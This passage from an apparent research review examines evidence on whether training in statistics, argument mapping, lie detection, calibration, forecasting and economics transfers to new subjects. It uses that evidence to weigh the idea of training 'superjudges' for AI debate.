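The full training multiplied the odds of a statistical answer by about two and a half. The worked examples all concerned measurable things, such as sports results, but they helped just as much on problems about lotteries and about personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a college. A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, varied the subject of the examples. Untrained students gave statistical answers 53% of the time, and trained students 72% to 81%. Trained students did not do significantly better on the kind of problem they had trained on than on other kinds.

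Training might simply have taught people to complain about small samples. Fong and colleagues checked this in the first experiment with seven problems where the complaint would be wrong, usually because the sample was large. Training made little difference on four of these, but on the other three the share of people who wrongly complained rose from about 10% to 16%. If correct uses of the rule count as hits and these complaints as false alarms, d′, a measure of discrimination, rises from roughly 1.4 to 1.6. By this rough estimate, about half of the increase in statistical answers reflects better discrimination, and the rest reflects a greater readiness to raise the objection.

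The most demanding test took place by telephone. Fong and colleagues picked 193 men at random from a university statistics course and called half of them in the first week of term and half in the last, claiming to be surveying opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The share who gave a statistical explanation, such as the winner having had an unusually good year, rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end. On a question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%. Two other questions showed no effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

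Fong and colleagues warned against assuming that transfer would always be this complete, partly because they tested people straight after the training. In a 1991 study, Fong and Nisbett examined the effect of delay. People tested immediately did as well on an untrained subject as on the trained one. After two weeks, trained people had kept their gains on the trained subject but lost some of their gains on the untrained one, though they still did better on it than people with no training.

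### What graduate schools teach

Law school might seem the closest training for judging debates. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), tested University of Michigan students when they began graduate school and retested them two years later. The retested group included 77 students of law, 87 of medicine, 24 of psychology and 18 of chemistry. The study had no comparison group outside graduate school, so it compared the disciplines with one another.

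One set of questions covered statistics and research methods, often in everyday settings. For example, a mayor credits his police chief with a 12% fall in crime, and the student has to recognise that an 18% fall in neighbouring cities undermines the claim. The test statistics imply that psychology students improved by about 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual gains varied) and medical students by 0.33. Law students improved by 0.13, which was not statistically significant, and chemistry students did not improve.

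Another set of problems tested "if–then" rules. Suppose that everyone entering a country must have had a cholera inoculation. One side of each passenger's form shows whether the passenger is entering or in transit, and the other side lists the passenger's inoculations. To check the rule, an official needs to turn over only the forms marked "entering" and the forms that list no cholera inoculation. Law students improved by 0.33 standard deviations on these problems, about as much as medical students. This evidence is weaker because the gains were not significant when Lehman and colleagues compared first-year students with a different group of third-year students.

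A third set tested students on recognising arguments, evaluating evidence and detecting analogies, which is closer to a debate judge's work. Lehman and colleagues included it as a control and expected only slight improvement in every field, which is what they found. Only the medical students' gain was significant. Law students started with slightly higher scores, but two years of legal training produced no clear gain in evaluating arguments in general.

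The results suggest that students learn the particular rules they practise in their field, but not all of those rules transfer to other problems. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a whole course in formal logic did not help people with problems like the cholera one, but brief instruction in how obligations work did. They proposed that the rules most likely to transfer are those people have already partly worked out from daily life, such as rules for judging causes or generalising from cases.

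### Critical-thinking courses and argument maps

Courses in critical thinking teach more than a single rule. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 effect sizes from randomised and non-randomised studies that compared taught students with others on standardised tests. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, so the average taught student scored higher than about 62% of the comparison students. Results varied widely between studies. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring seemed to help.

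Argument mapping, which was on Irving and Askell's list of ways to train judges, has produced one of the better results. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton University. Students used software to diagram the arguments in philosophy papers and got individual feedback every week. Their scores on the logical reasoning section of the US law school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of comparison students (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04).

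That section consists of short arguments on many subjects, with questions such as what an argument assumes or where it goes wrong. Outside knowledge helps little, so the result is fairly direct evidence that people can get better at analysing arguments on subjects they haven't studied. However, the students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, so some of the difference may come from who chose to take it. The weekly feedback may also have mattered as much as the diagrams.

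### How far the gains travelled

Barnett and Ceci proposed in 2002 that researchers record how training and test differ instead of arguing about whether transfer is "near" or "far". Their list covers the subject, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or with others, and the format. They also asked whether people must remember for themselves that a rule applies. In Fong and colleagues' laboratory experiments, the trained groups didn't have to, because they read in their test booklets that the law of large numbers might be helpful.

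| Test | Change of subject | Time since training | Setting and apparent purpose | Cue to use the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues, laboratory | From one kind of everyday problem to others | None | Same session | Explicit |
| Fong and colleagues, telephone | From a statistics course to sport | Last week of the course | Call at home, opinion survey | None |
| Lehman and colleagues | From a profession to everyday problems | Training still under way | University reasoning test | None |
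| Cullen and colleagues | From philosophy papers to short arguments on many subjects | End of the course | Reasoning test | Implied by the questions |

The telephone test differed most from the training in setting and purpose, and the experimenters gave the least help in it. The argument-mapping test had the most relevant task. None of the tests came long after training ended, which matters for a developer who wants to train judges once and rely on them for months. When people worked with others at all, those others were trying to help, whereas a debate judge hears from at least one person who is trying to mislead her.

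### Training people to catch liars

If one side in a debate is lying, a judge who could recognise liars would not need to follow the argument. Without training, people are poor at recognising lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) reviews research in which people who watched or read strangers' statements judged about 54% of them correctly. They did better on true statements (61%) than on lies (48%), because they tended to believe what they were told.

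Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies, with 3,614 participants in total, that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training improved accuracy at detecting deception by 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person above about 63% of untrained people. The effect was 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.33.

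In the eleven studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 on lies and by a negligible 0.06 on truths. Added suspicion alone would have lowered accuracy on truths, so it can't account for the whole gain. The gain depended on what the trainers told people to look for.

| Aim of the training | Change in accuracy on lies | Change in accuracy on truths |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting signs of lying | +0.55 | −0.05 |
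| Spotting signs of truthfulness | +0.25 | +0.78 |

The courses in the lower row look better, but there were only four here, and a single research group had run most courses of this type. They all taught people to examine the content of a statement instead of the speaker's behaviour. People recalling a real event tend to give more detail, correct themselves spontaneously and admit to gaps in their memory. Across seven studies, training on such cues improved overall accuracy by 0.65, compared with 0.28 for training on gestures and voice.

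These cues would probably not work in AI debate, because they distinguish remembered experiences from invented ones, and a debater arguing about cryptography isn't recalling an experience. A language model could also add details and small corrections to either side's case once doing so won debates.

Telling people after each verdict whether they were right had little effect. The average gain over four studies was 0.19, but it fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant when Hauch and colleagues removed one outlying study. Practice with feedback alone may therefore do little to train judges.

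Training people to read faces has done no better. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course on recognising fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no course. Each person then judged five videos, and the trained group did not outperform the other two.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) used four meta-analyses to test whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the signs are too weak. People mostly used the right signs, but liars' behaviour doesn't differ much from that of people telling the truth. Training can't help a judge use information that isn't there, which is also the problem with obfuscated arguments.

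### Games that teach the tricks of misinformation

Another approach is to teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, which should look the same whatever the subject. The best-known example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that over a million people have played. Players spend about 15 minutes acting as a fake news producer and gain followers by using six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Its designers wanted a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation", in which a weak dose of manipulation prepares people for stronger ones. In early trials, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before.

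Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, asked what had happened to the ratings of true headlines. Some of the original papers had left these ratings out of the main analysis, and one had not reported them at all. The two researchers obtained the data from five papers and calculated two scores for each person. The discrimination score is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that the person rates a random true headline above a random false one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The response bias score runs from −1 to +1, with higher scores meaning more reluctance to believe any headline.

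| Trial | People | Discrimination before and after | Response bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Comparison group | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021, second study | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
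| Comparison group | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In every trial in the table, players became noticeably more reluctant to believe headlines. Their discrimination barely changed in the 2020 trial and the 2021 *Bad News* trial. It improved among players of *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, but the comparison group improved nearly as much, and the difference between the two gains was about 0.01.

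The large 2019 trial had no comparison group, and its true and false headlines were badly matched. The two true headlines came from major news events, while the researchers made up the three false ones. Many players would have already known the true stories, so they could have become more suspicious of headlines in general without doubting those two.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that such a change could be harmful, since disbelieving sound evidence about vaccines may be worse than believing a rumour about phone masts. One likely cause of the change is that the game teaches players what falsehoods look like but hardly ever shows them true reports. Respectable newspapers also use emotional and polarising language, so these techniques are not reliable signs that a story is false.

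### The designers' replies and newer trials

Before the reanalysis, the designers of *Go Viral!* had considered whether their games made people generally sceptical. They argued that the drop in belief in true news was small and varied between studies, so it might come from the particular headlines used. That is plausible, because many of these trials used only a few true headlines. But the small number of headlines is an equally good reason to distrust the trials in which people got better at telling true news from false.

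A later trial of the game *Bad News* in India tested 1,002 people and found a gain in discrimination of 0.45 standard deviations, much larger than in other trials of the game. Everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination (0.04 standard deviations) or in response bias. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably, but could have missed a smaller one.

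The designers have since begun to test discrimination directly. It was one of the research questions in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024). But that study used average ratings, which Seabrooke and colleagues argue can't fully separate discrimination from bias.

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the games might affect how people judge real news, and added exercises that give players feedback on their answers. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of an experiment with 2,558 people, discrimination improved by 0.06 standard deviations among players who did the exercises, while those who only played the game showed a non-significant change of −0.05. Suspicion rose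 by 0.16 with the exercises and by 0.35 without them. In another experiment in the paper, with 882 people, discrimination rose by 0.19 and suspicion fell slightly.

Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains from feedback negligible. That is fair for the effect of 0.06 but harsh for the 0.19, which is close to the usual threshold for a small effect. They also call the gain in a 2024 trial of 516 Swedish school students negligible, giving an effect of 0.06. This second 0.06 may be a different statistic, because the students' average discrimination score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 and the result was highly significant. But the trial had no comparison group and used the same headlines before and after.

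More specific training may do better. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three preregistered randomised trials of a game about vaccines, with 2,326 participants. Players became significantly better at telling vaccine misinformation from other material and at identifying the techniques it used. But the game and the test were both about vaccines, so the result is not evidence that these skills transfer to other subjects.

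Critics of the games have not found a better general method either. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) compared two versions of training based on examples of true and false news with *Bad News* and with no training. Among the 282 Americans tested, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they told true news from false.

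### Better judgment or more suspicion

Seabrooke and colleagues list twelve earlier experiments with *Bad News* that measured both discrimination and response bias. In ten, players became significantly more suspicious of at least one set of headlines. In five, at least one group became significantly better at telling true from false, though in one of those five the improvement appeared only after the feedback exercises. Only one experiment found better discrimination without added suspicion. If people reject more falsehoods after training, that is therefore weak evidence that they have learned to judge. For a developer, the added suspicion matters mainly when the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, because it cancels out when the judge must choose between two.

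Transfer is best supported for two narrow, specific rules about evidence: small samples mislead, and a change can't be credited to a cause without a comparison. Practice in mapping arguments may transfer more broadly, but the comparison supporting this is less secure. Teaching formal logic or lists of liars' mannerisms has worked poorly. Willingham's objection still holds in part, since a judge can apply a rule about samples only after recognising a sample in the debate. In the first experiment by Fong and colleagues, people recognised samples in 75% of problems with an obvious element of chance but in only 33% of those about personal impressions. Once they had recognised a sample, they applied the rule about equally well in both kinds of problem.

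An opponent could supply that recognition, but none of these experiments had two skilled arguers contesting a case before the person being tested. One of Fong and colleagues' problems shows what a debate might change. A brewery suspects that its new bottles jam the filling machine, so the foreman tests 300 cases and finds hardly any jams. The sample is large enough to satisfy a judge who had learned only to ask about sample size. But mechanics had serviced the machine just before the test. In a debate, the side arguing against the bottles would have a strong reason to mention this, and the judge would have to decide how much the servicing mattered.

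## Calibration and forecasting programmes

A judge who has learned to look for small samples and missing comparisons still has to decide how much each should change her mind. Calibration courses train people to put a number on that uncertainty. Researchers have used forecasting tournaments to test whether a short general course helps people across dozens of unrelated political questions.

### How calibration training works

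A trainee reads a batch of factual statements, such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus", marks each one true or false, and says how confident she is, from 50% to 100%. The trainer groups her answers by stated confidence and shows her how many in each group were right. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, which describes one such course, gives the example of someone who is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% confident. She can start writing 65% whenever she feels 80% confident, then do another batch to see whether the correction worked.

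Some courses also ask for ranges, such as two years between which the trainee is 90% sure that Shakespeare was born. Over 20 such questions, a calibrated person's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values, and they would contain fewer than 14 by chance only about once in 400 attempts. A single batch can therefore reveal serious overconfidence. To correct it, the trainer asks whether the trainee would rather win a prize if her range contains the answer or if a spinner with a 90% chance of winning comes up. If she prefers the spinner, she is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

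None of this depends on the subject of the questions, so in principle the habit could carry over to anything. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this in *Training for calibration*. Their trainees made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

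An improvement that stops after one round of feedback looks more like a single correction, such as "be less sure", than a growing ability to notice when one is likely to be wrong. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction learned on hard questions could make their calibration worse on easy ones. That may be why the gain didn't extend to two of the tasks, though Lichtenstein and Fischhoff didn't explain why it failed to.

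In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They argued that someone who never learns the outcomes should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose a judge gives 80% to each of ten claims that are all true if one laboratory's measurements are sound and all false otherwise. She knows in advance that the share of true claims will be either 100% or 0%, even if 80% is the right probability for each. Judges of debates without an answer key would face this problem whenever several verdicts rest on the same assumption.

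### Whether practice on trivia improves real forecasts

Douglas Hubbard, whose company sells a calibration course, writes in his book *How to Measure Anything* that trainees later made better predictions about new technology. He relies on his own figures, which don't come from a published controlled trial.

Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested the course independently in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took the online course, which typically lasts three to four hours. Before and after it, they answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two large cities had more people, and gave 90% confidence ranges for the populations of 20 cities.

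The analysts' ranges had been too narrow, and the course improved them. But the analysts had already been underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident in general, without making them better at monitoring their own judgment. Similarly, players of *Bad News* became more suspicious of headlines without becoming much better at sorting them. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course.

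A general loss of confidence could even make these analysts' real forecasts worse. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research by Mandel and a colleague on more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, which found that analysts were underconfident, perhaps because they expect to be blamed for confident mistakes.

Other published trials had people practise on forecasts instead of trivia. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, gave people four sessions of 55 forecasts each and compared several kinds of feedback. Kelly and Mandel list this among the studies suggesting that feedback on one's own record can improve calibration. This supports practising on forecasts to improve at forecasting, but the claim that practising on trivia also improves forecasting still rests on the seller's figures and the modest, patchy transfer that Lichtenstein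 and Fischhoff found.

### An hour of training and a year of forecasts

The evidence for general training is much better when the training teaches rules of reasoning. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported on the first two years, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported on all four years.

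The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. They gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and they could revise their answers until the question closed, on average about three months after it opened. The project randomly assigned them to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour.

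The most important lesson was to start from a comparison class, a set of similar cases, and ask how often the event happened in them. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the US intelligence estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Three of 18 countries in the Middle East, or about 17%, had such weapons. That figure wasn't enough to settle the question, but it could have led analysts to ask what justified moving from 17% to near certainty. The module also taught participants to average several estimates, use polls and statistical models, extrapolate trends with care, and watch for overconfidence and the tendency to seek only confirming evidence. A second version in the first year taught participants to imagine different scenarios and question their assumptions.

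The tournament used the original Brier score, which on a two-outcome question is twice the score defined earlier. Lower is still better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario module | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
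| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The largest gain, from 0.39 to 0.34, is equivalent to always putting 59% instead of 56% on the outcome that happened. Forecasters don't differ much from one another, so even these small yearly gains come to roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of the spread between them. This matches or exceeds the gain from the average critical-thinking course, and took only an hour's work. Chang and colleagues included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the groups they compared may have differed slightly from the ones the project had randomised.

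The benefit lasted through each forecasting season, about eight to ten months. Irving and Askell (2019) put the duration at one to two years. But trainees could reopen the module at any time, and the project revised it from year to year, so the tournament did not test whether a single lesson still helps after two years without review.

Experience without instruction did little to improve forecasting. In the second year, untrained people who had already forecast for a season scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the experienced group scored 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33. Like the trainees in the lie-detection studies, the experienced forecasters had been told how well they were doing, but this feedback hadn't helped much.

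### Calibration, discrimination and effort

Training reduced overconfidence, but Mellers and colleagues found a clearer effect on resolution, the part of the Brier score closest to discrimination. Their test statistics for the first year imply that training accounts for about 2% of the variation between forecasters in resolution and about 0.4% in calibration, and the second year's results are similar. The percentages are low because forecasters differ for many other reasons. The scores therefore improved partly because trained forecasters had learned to separate events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The city-population test showed no sign of such learning.

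This is encouraging but ambiguous for a debate judge, because better resolution in a tournament can come from weighing evidence better or from finding better evidence. A judge gets most of her evidence from the arguers, whereas forecasters could read whatever they liked, and from the third year the module explicitly told them to look for the right information.

Trained people also worked harder at each question in some years. In the third year they made 4.3 forecasts per question, against 1.9 for untrained people, and Chang and colleagues estimate that this extra updating explained part of the training's benefit in the first and third years. Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after accounting for the number and timing of forecasts. Effort therefore explains only part of the benefit, and that part would be less useful to a judge who hears one debate and gives one verdict.

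The project also allows a rough comparison between general rules and subject knowledge. From the third year, the module included advice about politics, such as identifying the powerful players and learning the norms of institutions. In the fourth year, trainees ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when trainees cited comparison classes, while the political principles as a group had no detectable association with accuracy (p = 0.78). But trainees chose which principles to use, and questions with an obvious comparison class may have been easier.

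Knowledge of politics also mattered, and four pieces of general advice were not much of a substitute for having followed politics for years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's participants, found that political knowledge was one of the key predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, open-mindedness and training.

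### From superforecasters to superjudges

After the first year, the Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, into five teams. These "superforecasters" did far better than everyone else in the second year. In the first week of questions that stayed open for at least a month, they scored 0.25, while trained members of ordinary teams scored 0.40 (lower is better). Their scores did not fall back towards the average, as they should have if luck had put them at the top, and according to *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), they held up the following year as well.

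In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell took these forecasters as their model for judges. They wanted people who could do well on questions outside their expertise, and the forecasters were amateurs who had outperformed many professionals and whose success could be traced to methods that others could learn. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could "find, train, or assemble" superjudges in the same way. They also noted that collecting enough good questions had been much of the difficulty in forecasting research, and they expected the same for debate.

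Training had the smallest effect of the three routes in the forecasting results. Teamwork helped forecasters more than the training module did. Superforecasters stood out because of selection, teamwork and effort, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. A developer who copied the whole programme would spend more on choosing and organising judges than on teaching them.

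The larger difficulty is that nobody was trying to mislead the forecasters, whereas a debater selects evidence with the judge in mind. For example, Chang and colleagues calculate that eight of 194 countries, or about 4%, had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons when the Iraq war began, that 13% had weapons of mass destruction of any kind, and that 17% of countries in the Middle East did. All three figures are starting points for the question about Iraq. One debater can correctly offer the judge 4% and the other 17%, and a judge trained to begin with a comparison class still has to decide which class is the right one. That takes some knowledge of the subject, or an opposing debater who can explain, in terms the judge understands, why the other figure misleads.

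A weakness on some rare kind of question does little harm to a forecaster's average score. One question in the first year asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Good forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, but it was one of 85 questions and the teams still did better over the year. Such a weakness could do more harm in a judge, because debaters trained to win would look for it and steer as many debates as they could towards it.

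The comparison has recently become relevant to model judges as well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in one recent season a team of ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The question of transfer arises here too, since Alexander thinks the next task is to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a party won an election.

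### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters earned the title by forecasting world politics. Forecasting technical subjects alongside experts is a better test of whether their skill is general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They exchanged arguments over several months and were rewarded for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people more accurate. Nobody was assigned a false position to defend, so the exchange was much less adversarial than a debate.

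The two groups still ended far apart on the largest question, the probability of human extinction by 2100. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median estimate as 6% and the superforecasters' as 1%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

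Equal scores overall would suggest that general skill can make up for a lack of expertise, but the results on the AI questions were different. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
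| Best AI score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, the reading questions used in several debate experiments | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated what would happen, but the group with subject knowledge did so by less.

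The climate questions complicate this explanation, because the superforecasters were closer than the experts although they knew less about the subject. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

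They had expected less change than the experts did in both fields. That would make them less accurate on AI, where change was fast, and more accurate on green technology, where it was slow, even if their skill and knowledge made no difference in either field. It would be a kind of response bias, and a sensible one for world politics, where most of the upheavals people ask about don't happen. Over the 38 questions, always predicting no change did at least as well as individual members of either group, and so did extending the current trend.

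The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of the long-term risks. A developer therefore could not use these results to settle the dispute over extinction by siding with the better short-term forecasters. The same problem would arise if the judges who were most accurate on questions with known answers disagreed about a question without one.

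### Forecasts of AI since 2025

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

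Todd, a writer who follows AI closely, joined a forecasting panel in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. He attributes his early errors to two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he set his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The Good Judgment Project's training covers extrapolation, but it couldn't have taught him which of the two trends would continue or how benchmark scores usually climb.

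Expertise did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

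These results are good evidence against the strongest version of the superjudge idea, in which reasoning skill makes subject knowledge unnecessary. The superforecasters had a proven record and, in the 2022 tournament, months of access to the experts' arguments, yet they gave less than half as much probability as the experts did to what happened. But the results can't establish how much knowledge is worth in general. The forecasts all depended on how fast one technology would improve, so anyone who misjudged its pace would be wrong about mathematics, exams and revenue together. Like the ten claims that rest on one laboratory, these misses amount to far fewer independent errors than they seem to. A group that always expects rapid change would also have forecast well in this period, whether or not it understood AI.

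To distinguish forecasters' knowledge of a subject from a general tendency to expect change or stability, researchers need the same people to forecast several subjects that changed at different speeds. The tournament's next large group of questions, which resolves in 2030, covers AI again, along with global temperatures, solar and wind power, and public health emergencies.

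## Training for judges, jurors, reviewers and raters

In an American antitrust trial, each side usually hires an economist, and a judge who may never have studied economics has to decide which is right. This is closer to judging a debate than forecasting is, because both experts know more than the judge and both sides want to win. But courts can't check their verdicts against known correct ones. If a judge blocks a merger, for example, nobody learns what prices would have been if it had gone ahead. Researchers who study people in such jobs therefore have to measure something other than correct verdicts, or create cases whose correct verdicts they know.

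### Economics lessons for federal judges

In 1976 the Law and Economics Center, now at George Mason University, began teaching federal judges basic economics in a course of about two weeks. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, examined whether the course improved antitrust decisions. They collected 714 decisions from 1996 to 2006, of which 97 were written by judges who had already taken the course. They had no independent way to tell which decisions were correct, so they used appeals as a sign of error. They argued that appeals are expensive and that the parties have their own economists to tell them whether the judge got the economics wrong.

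Parties appealed 23% of the trained judges' decisions and 36% of the other judges'. Part of that gap is unrelated to training. The sample included 73 decisions by administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission, none of whom had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of those decisions. Baye and Wright therefore repeated the analysis without those decisions, adjusting for the type of case, the kind of plaintiff and the region. They also separated simple cases from complex ones, counting a case as complex if the decision contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "expert report". The confidence intervals below are calculated from their test statistics.

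| Cases | Change in appeal rate with training | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | −9.5 points | −21 to +2 |
| Complex | +8.0 points | −13 to +29 |

Baye and Wright conclude that the course helped judges with simple cases but not with complex ones. They may be right, but the gain in simple cases is only marginally significant, and the interval for complex cases is wide enough to include an equally large gain. Reversals are a more direct sign of error, but there were too few to be conclusive. Higher courts overturned about 3 of 22 appealed decisions by trained judges and about 52 of 219 by other judges.

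Appeals have another weakness as a measure. By 1990 the course had taught about 40% of sitting federal judges, including 67 appeals court judges. A party deciding whether to appeal has to predict what those judges will think. A wrong decision may look hard to overturn if it is based on the course's reasoning, because the judges reviewing it learned the same economics.

If the gain is real, it is probably evidence against a separable skill of judging, because antitrust law is largely applied economics and the course taught judges the subject they would be ruling on. Practice didn't seem to be a substitute for the course. Judges who had written more antitrust opinions did not have significantly fewer appeals, although most judges in the sample had written few or none. For complex cases, Baye and Wright suggest more advanced economics training or court-appointed experts. None of the judges in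 their sample had used such experts.

### Verdicts that moved after the course

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studied the same course on a much larger scale, using about 200,000 appeals court decisions and a million criminal sentences. It compared each judge's decisions before and after attending with those of colleagues who attended in other years. The course was often full and took judges in order of application, so the exact year a judge attended was partly luck.

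After the course, appeals judges voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The evidence that the course caused these changes is good but not conclusive. In some versions of the analysis, votes on the agencies had begun to shift in the three years before judges attended, and Ash and colleagues couldn't rule out a similar problem with the sentencing results.

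The change in sentencing is the more surprising of the two, because the course did not emphasise criminal law and economic reasoning doesn't clearly favour prison. It can justify harsher sentences as a deterrent, or fewer prison terms because prison is costly for taxpayers and families. Something the judges learned seems to have carried over to a subject they hardly studied on the course. But sentences have no answer key, so nobody can tell whether the judges' decisions improved.

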